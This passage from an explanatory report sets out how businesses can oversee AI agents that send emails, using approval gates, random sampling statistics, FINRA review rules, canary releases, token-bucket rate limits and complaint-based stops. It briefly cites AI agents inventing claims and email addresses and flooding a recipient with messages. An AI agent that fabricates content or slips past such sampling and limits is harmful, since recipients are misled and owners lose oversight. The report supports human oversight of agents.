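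She could approve only first contacts. If five of the 40 emails go to new people, she needs two and a half minutes to review them, and may read those five more carefully than she would read all 40. The program can apply this rule by checking whether she has received email from an address before, without relying on the agent's judgment. It should treat a reply as a first contact if the agent has added a new person to it.

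A sensible reviewer at this gate would have stopped the email to Rob Pike, but the gate would have let through Air Canada's wrong answer about bereavement fares. The owner should therefore also hold replies that could do serious harm, such as those that agree a price, promise a refund or disclose personal information. Software can easily detect an attachment or an amount of money. Detecting a promise takes a model, which will sometimes miss one, so it is safer to list the few kinds of reply that may skip approval, such as answers about opening hours, and hold the rest.

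Some products let an owner restrict the recipients instead. OpenAI's *ChatGPT workspace agents for Enterprise and Business* describes a rule that lets an agent email only addresses at a chosen domain. A company could let its agent email colleagues freely and require approval for everyone else. The agent could still send colleagues an embarrassing email, but it couldn't email an offer to a customer without approval.

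An owner could start by approving everything and then exempt the kinds of message that have caused no trouble. If she has checked 100 replies about opening hours and found no mistakes, the true error rate is probably below about 3%. That may be good enough for opening hours, where a mistake means a wasted trip, but not for allergy advice. The estimate holds only if she would have noticed a mistake, so she should test whether she catches a few planted errors before she stops reviewing those replies.

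## Sampling and rate limits

Sampling helps an owner who no longer reads every reply find out when replies go wrong. Rate limits help keep a fault from reaching thousands of people before she notices it.

### How many messages to check

If a share *p* of an agent's messages contain a fault, the probability that *n* random checks all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When 1% of messages contain the fault, 100 checks have about a 37% chance of missing it, and it takes 299 checks to bring that chance below 5%.

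| Share of messages with the fault | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every fault she reads. If she notices only half, a 1% fault takes 598 checks to find. The figures also assume random checks, but an owner who reads the latest few messages each morning will mostly see what the agent wrote overnight.

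The chance of finding a fault depends on the number of messages checked and hardly at all on the total, unless the checks cover a large part of it, so a fixed percentage can mislead. Checking 5% of 200 messages means reading 10, which gives only about a 10% chance of finding a fault that affects 1% of messages. With 200,000 messages, the same rate means reading 10,000, far more than needed to find that fault. CPA Practice Advisor describes review rates of 5% to 10% in financial firms as evidence for examiners that a firm is checking. A small business would do better to choose a number of checks and let them add up over several weeks, restarting the count whenever it changes the model or its instructions.

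### How many bad messages go out first

If a share *p* of an agent's messages are bad and its owner checks a share *s* of messages as the agent sends them, she catches the first bad one after 1/(*s* × *p*) messages on average. For example, if 2% are bad and she checks 5%, the average wait is 1,000 messages, but about one time in 20 it will be longer than 3,000.

On average, 20 of those 1,000 messages are bad, including the one she catches. This number is 1/*s*, so it depends only on the share she checks. A rarer fault takes longer to catch, but the average is still 20 bad messages. She can choose *s* by deciding how many messages with a particular fault she could accept before finding out. She could tolerate giving twenty customers the wrong closing time, but not sending twenty customers' medical details to strangers, so replies containing such details need approval.

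Sampling suits frequent replies because their faults tend to repeat, so catching one wrong answer can prevent hundreds more. Customers ask the same questions, and an agent that misstates the refund policy will probably do so again until somebody corrects its instructions.

The faults in first contacts are more often specific to the recipient, such as an invented detail about one stranger's company. Catching one shows that the agent invents details, but doesn't identify the other emails that contain them. The owner also finds out later. If 2% of messages are bad and 5% are checked, the owner of an agent that sends 2,000 replies a day will find the first bad one after half a day on average. If the agent sends 150 first contacts a day, it will take almost a week.

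### How brokers' messages are checked

When email arrived, American brokerage firms had to choose between approving messages and sampling them. *Regulatory Notice 07-59* (2007), from FINRA, the industry body that regulates these firms, explains that they once had to review all of their brokers' correspondence about securities transactions. The growth of email made this difficult, and in 1998 the rules changed to let firms design their own reviews.

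According to a summary by the law firm WilmerHale (2007), a draft of the 2007 guidance allowed firms to read a reasonable percentage of messages at random, with no fixed minimum, and encouraged them to search for suspicious words as well. Using both methods helps because a word search can find a rare dangerous message that a small sample would probably miss, and a random sample can find a fault that nobody thought to put on the word list. FINRA also requires a record of who reviewed a message, when, and what the firm did about any serious problem. Under its rule, merely opening a message does not count as reviewing it.

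FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public* sets approval requirements by audience size. A supervisor must generally approve a message before it goes to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. Firms have more freedom in how they review messages to 25 or fewer. One check protects every recipient when they all get the same text. The rule works less well for an AI sales agent that writes a different email to each of 1,000 people, since each email might count as correspondence with one person. Plyler (2025), in *FINRA highlights trends and risks in member firms use of GenAI*, notes that a chatbot's output can fall into either category, depending on its audience and distribution. Firms should test these tools regularly and monitor both prompts and outputs.

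In July 2026, FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* proposed dropping the general requirement for advance approval, partly because of the speed and volume of AI-generated messages. Each firm would decide which kinds of message need approval, considering factors such as the product's complexity, who prepared the message and whether similar messages have caused problems before. Firms would remain fully responsible for what they send.

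The notice also gives figures that support checking new senders more closely. From 2023 to 2025, 69% of the 1,295 communications that new firms filed in their first year failed to meet the standards. Among the 172,898 that firms filed after first use, 10% failed. The two groups contain different kinds of material, and the figures don't separate AI-written text from the rest, so they can't predict an agent's error rate. But they suggest that an owner should read everything at first and move to sampling later. FINRA can also make a firm that has broken the rules resume filing its communications in advance. An owner could go back to approving every refund message after finding a serious mistake in one.

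CPA Practice Advisor argues that AI weakens the case for sampling, which was that people couldn't read everything. A model can read every message, but it will miss some faults, as Anthropic's checker did, so a person should also read a random sample of the messages it passes. Without that sample, the owner can't measure how much the model misses.

### Checking a campaign's first messages

A fault in a campaign often affects many of its messages, because they share a template, a prompt or a mailing list. If an agent sends 1,000 emails in an hour and somebody reads 50 of them the next day, they will find the fault only after everyone has received it. The owner should hold the campaign until somebody has checked the first messages. One check is enough to find a fault that is in every message, and five checks will miss a fault that is in half of them only about 3% of the time.

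Factories make a similar decision in acceptance sampling, where they inspect part of a batch and then accept or reject all of it. They often allow a few defects to avoid rejecting good batches. Suppose a company generates a campaign's drafts in advance, reads 100 at random, and releases the campaign if no more than two contain a minor mistake. A campaign would pass about 92% of the time if 1% of its drafts had mistakes, and about 12% of the time if 5% did. The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives the usual targets as a 5% risk of rejecting a good batch and a 10% risk of accepting a bad one. The company should not release the campaign if any draft in the sample contains a serious fault, such as a disclosure of private information.

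*Lot-by-Lot Acceptance Sampling for Attributes*, a chapter in another standard textbook, also covers rectifying inspection, in which the inspector checks the rest of a rejected batch and replaces the defective items. With generated emails, it will usually be quicker to correct the prompt, generate new drafts and sample again.

Software companies often test new versions on a small share of users first, a practice known as canarying. In an example from Google's *Canarying Releases*, a version that fails on 20% of requests but handles only 5% of traffic causes an overall failure rate of 1%. The navigation company Waze estimates that canarying can prevent a quarter of its incidents (Davidovich and Chamley, *Canary analysis*). There appears to be no comparable figure from real-world use for messages from AI agents.

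The benefit might be smaller for messages than for software. A company can return users to the old version of a program, but it can't take back an email. A false email also doesn't produce error codes the way a failing program does, so the company won't get a signal unless a recipient complains. Somebody therefore has to read the first messages rather than just wait for complaints.

The first group must be large enough to represent the rest. Google advises that fewer requests are needed when they are more alike. A delivery notice in which only the date changes needs only a few checks, but emails that a model writes individually need many more. The company should draw the first group at random from the whole list, because an agent that starts with its easiest recipients will make the campaign look better than it is.

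Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* explains that a small first stage can reveal obvious harm, such as a fivefold rise in crashes, but not subtle effects. Complaints about email are so rare that even a fivefold rise can go unnoticed in a small first stage. If the complaint rate rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, there is a 22% chance that the first 300 emails will produce no complaints.

A comparison group makes the results easier to interpret. *Canary analysis* (2018) describes a Google system that tests whether a new version is "meaningfully worse" than the old one running at the same time. A company that changes its agent's instructions could keep some customers on the old instructions for a day. If both groups complain more than usual, the cause may be a late delivery rather than the new instructions.

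A single check at the start can miss a fault that develops later. Most of the AI Village's Claude agents began inventing claims only after five to ten emails. A company could release 30 messages, then 200, then the rest, and read a new random sample before each release.

### The token bucket

The token bucket, a method from computer networking, is a common way to limit a sending rate. The bucket holds up to *b* tokens and gains *r* new ones an hour until it is full. Each message uses one token, and the agent can't send when the bucket is empty. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a chapter in a networking textbook, explains that a full bucket lets the sender transmit a burst as large as the bucket's capacity. After that, the refill rate determines how fast messages can go out, according to the tutorial from ONL, a networking laboratory.

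Each message uses one token, so an agent whose bucket starts with *b* tokens and gains *r* an hour can send at most *b* + *rt* messages in *t* hours. Suppose the bucket starts with 10 tokens and gains 20 an hour, and a faulty agent tries to send a message every five seconds. If the owner takes three hours to notice, at most 10 + 20 × 3 = 70 messages go out, compared with 2,160 without the limit.

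A simpler rule, such as 20 messages per clock hour, would let the agent send 20 messages at 9:59 and another 20 at 10:00. The token bucket in the example would allow only 10 or 11 in those two minutes.

The owner must also decide what happens to messages that exceed the limit. If the program puts them in a queue, the faulty agent will have about 2,090 waiting after three hours. At 20 an hour, they will keep going out for more than four days, even if somebody fixes the agent. The program should alert the owner when a queue builds up, and she should clear it before letting the agent send again. If the alert lets her stop the agent within 15 minutes, no more than 15 messages will go out.

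*LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, recommends rate limits for AI agents to reduce how many harmful actions occur before monitoring can find them, though it notes that the limits don't prevent such actions. *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* (Meiri, 2026) reports that the 2026 edition of OWASP's list moved excessive agency up to third place. The higher ranking shows that security specialists take the problem seriously, but it doesn't measure how much rate limits help. The formula guarantees a maximum number of messages, but nobody appears to have published a field study of how much harm such limits prevent when agents email or text people.

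A rate limit also does nothing about a single terrible message. One email that reveals a customer's illness needs only one token.

### Caps on recipients, new contacts and accounts

A limit on total messages still lets an agent send them all to one person. In the token bucket example, all 70 messages could go to the same phone. A cap for each recipient would have helped Chris Boyd's wife more than a cap on the total. One reasonable rule allows two messages in a row without an answer, then requires approval. The count should reset when a person writes back, but not when an out-of-office message arrives, because otherwise two automated systems could keep replying to each other indefinitely.

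First contacts need their own cap. A limit of 200 messages an hour may suit a busy support desk, but if it covers every kind of message, it also lets the agent write to 200 strangers an hour. The program can set separate limits for replies and first contacts, so that a surge in one doesn't use up the allowance for the other. It can use the mail records to tell them apart, as an approval gate does.

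Limits should also apply across accounts. If a company runs ten agents and gives each the bucket in the example, they can send 700 messages in three hours. They can also write to the same person without any agent exceeding its cap, as happened to Jeff Sebo with the iLands agents. To prevent this, every agent has to check a shared record of recipients before it sends. The company must also block agents from opening new accounts, since messages sent from those accounts wouldn't appear in the record.

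Caps sometimes stop messages that people need. A guesthouse agent that has sent a family two unanswered messages about parking should still be able to tell them that the boiler has failed. The owner can reserve a small part of the agent's message allowance for emergency messages whose wording she has already approved.

### Stopping when people complain

An automatic stop suspends sending when too many people object or too many messages fail to arrive. Amazon Web Services (AWS) does this to companies that use its Simple Email Service. AWS's *Reputation metrics messages* gives these thresholds:

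| | Account goes under review | AWS may pause sending |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints, such as spam reports | 0.1% of emails | 0.5% of emails |
| Hard bounces, mostly from addresses that don't exist | 5% of emails | 10% of emails |

The bounce threshold is useful for agents because they sometimes invent addresses, as the AI Village's agents did in autumn 2025. They used Gmail, not Amazon's service, but a similar rule would probably have stopped them early. Bounces usually arrive quickly and don't depend on anyone complaining. Bounces would not have prevented the email to Rob Pike, whose address was real.

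AWS's *Amazon SES Sending review process FAQs* explains that a company under review can normally continue to send email while it fixes the problem. AWS can pause an account without a review if the problem is very serious or has happened several times. An owner who wants a faster response has to build her own mechanism for stopping messages.

Complaint rates are unreliable for small senders. One complaint about 50 emails is a rate of 2%, four times the level at which AWS may pause an account, yet it could easily be bad luck. Conversely, if 2% of recipients would complain, there is still a 36% chance that none of the first 50 will. AWS partly deals with this by calculating rates over a "representative volume" of email, which differs from sender to sender, instead of a fixed period. But a new agent has no history to use, and would have to send almost 3,000 emails without a complaint to show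 with 95% confidence that its complaint rate was below 0.1%.

For first contacts, a simpler rule is that the agent stops sending after one complaint until a person has read it. An agent that sends 150 first messages a day with a complaint rate of 0.1% would stop about once a week, which is a small interruption for learning why a stranger was annoyed.

That rule would be too strict for an agent that sends 2,000 replies a day, because it would get about two complaints a day at the same rate. Suppose the owner sets the stop at seven complaints in a day. If complaints are independent, chance alone would trigger the stop less than once in 200 days. If the rate rose to 0.5%, the stop would have about an 87% chance of triggering on the first day.

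Complaints are a poor check on accuracy, as are customers' reactions to WhatsApp's trial sends. An owner should therefore not run fewer random checks just because nobody has complained.

### A design for 2,150 messages a day

Suppose a company's agent sends 2,000 replies and 150 first contacts a day, and a person needs one minute to check each message. Checking all of them would take almost 36 hours, which is more than four people working full time could do in a day. Approving every first contact would take 2.5 hours, and checking 5% of the replies would take another 1.7 hours. One person could do both in a little over half a working day.

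The daily sample of 100 replies has an 87% chance of finding a fault on the first day if the fault affects 2% of replies. If it affects 1%, the chance is 63% on the first day and about 95% after three days. For a fault that affects one reply in 1,000, it would take a month to reach a 95% chance. This is another reason to approve risky replies, such as those that promise money, before they go out.

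The workload depends heavily on the assumptions.

| | First contacts | Replies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 2.5 hours | 1.7 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Checking a first contact takes three minutes | 7.5 hours | 1.7 hours | 9.2 hours |
| The company checks 10% of replies | 2.5 hours | 3.3 hours | 5.8 hours |
| It also approves 60 risky replies a day | 2.5 hours | 2.6 hours | 5.1 hours |
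| The agent sends 20,000 replies, and the company checks 5% | 2.5 hours | 16.7 hours | 19.2 hours |
| The agent sends 20,000 replies, and the company checks 100 | 2.5 hours | 1.7 hours | 4.2 hours |

Three minutes may be more realistic for a first contact, because the reviewer has to look up the recipient. At that rate, one person could not keep up with the plan. The company could review half of the first contacts and send the rest unreviewed, or it could cap them at 75 a day and review them all. Either option takes 3.75 hours of review a day. The cap is better unless the unreviewed emails are valuable enough to justify the mistakes in them, and a company that thinks they are should be willing to pay another reviewer.

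At 20,000 replies a day, checking 100 of them gives the same chance of noticing a 2% fault as before, but ten times as many customers receive a bad answer each day. The company should check more replies as it grows because each day a fault goes unnoticed does more harm.

Whenever the company changes the model or its instructions, it could also hold the first 30 replies for a person to read. This takes half an hour and gives about a 96% chance of finding a fault that affects one reply in ten.

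The rate limit has to leave room for busy periods. If most replies go out over ten hours, the average is 200 an hour, so the company might choose a bucket that holds 50 tokens and gains 300 an hour. If staff notice a runaway agent within an hour, it can send at most 350 replies. If they go home at six and return at eight the next morning, the same bucket would allow 4,250. Lowering the overnight limit to 10 tokens and 20 an hour would reduce that to 290, although some customers who write at night might have to wait until morning for an answer.
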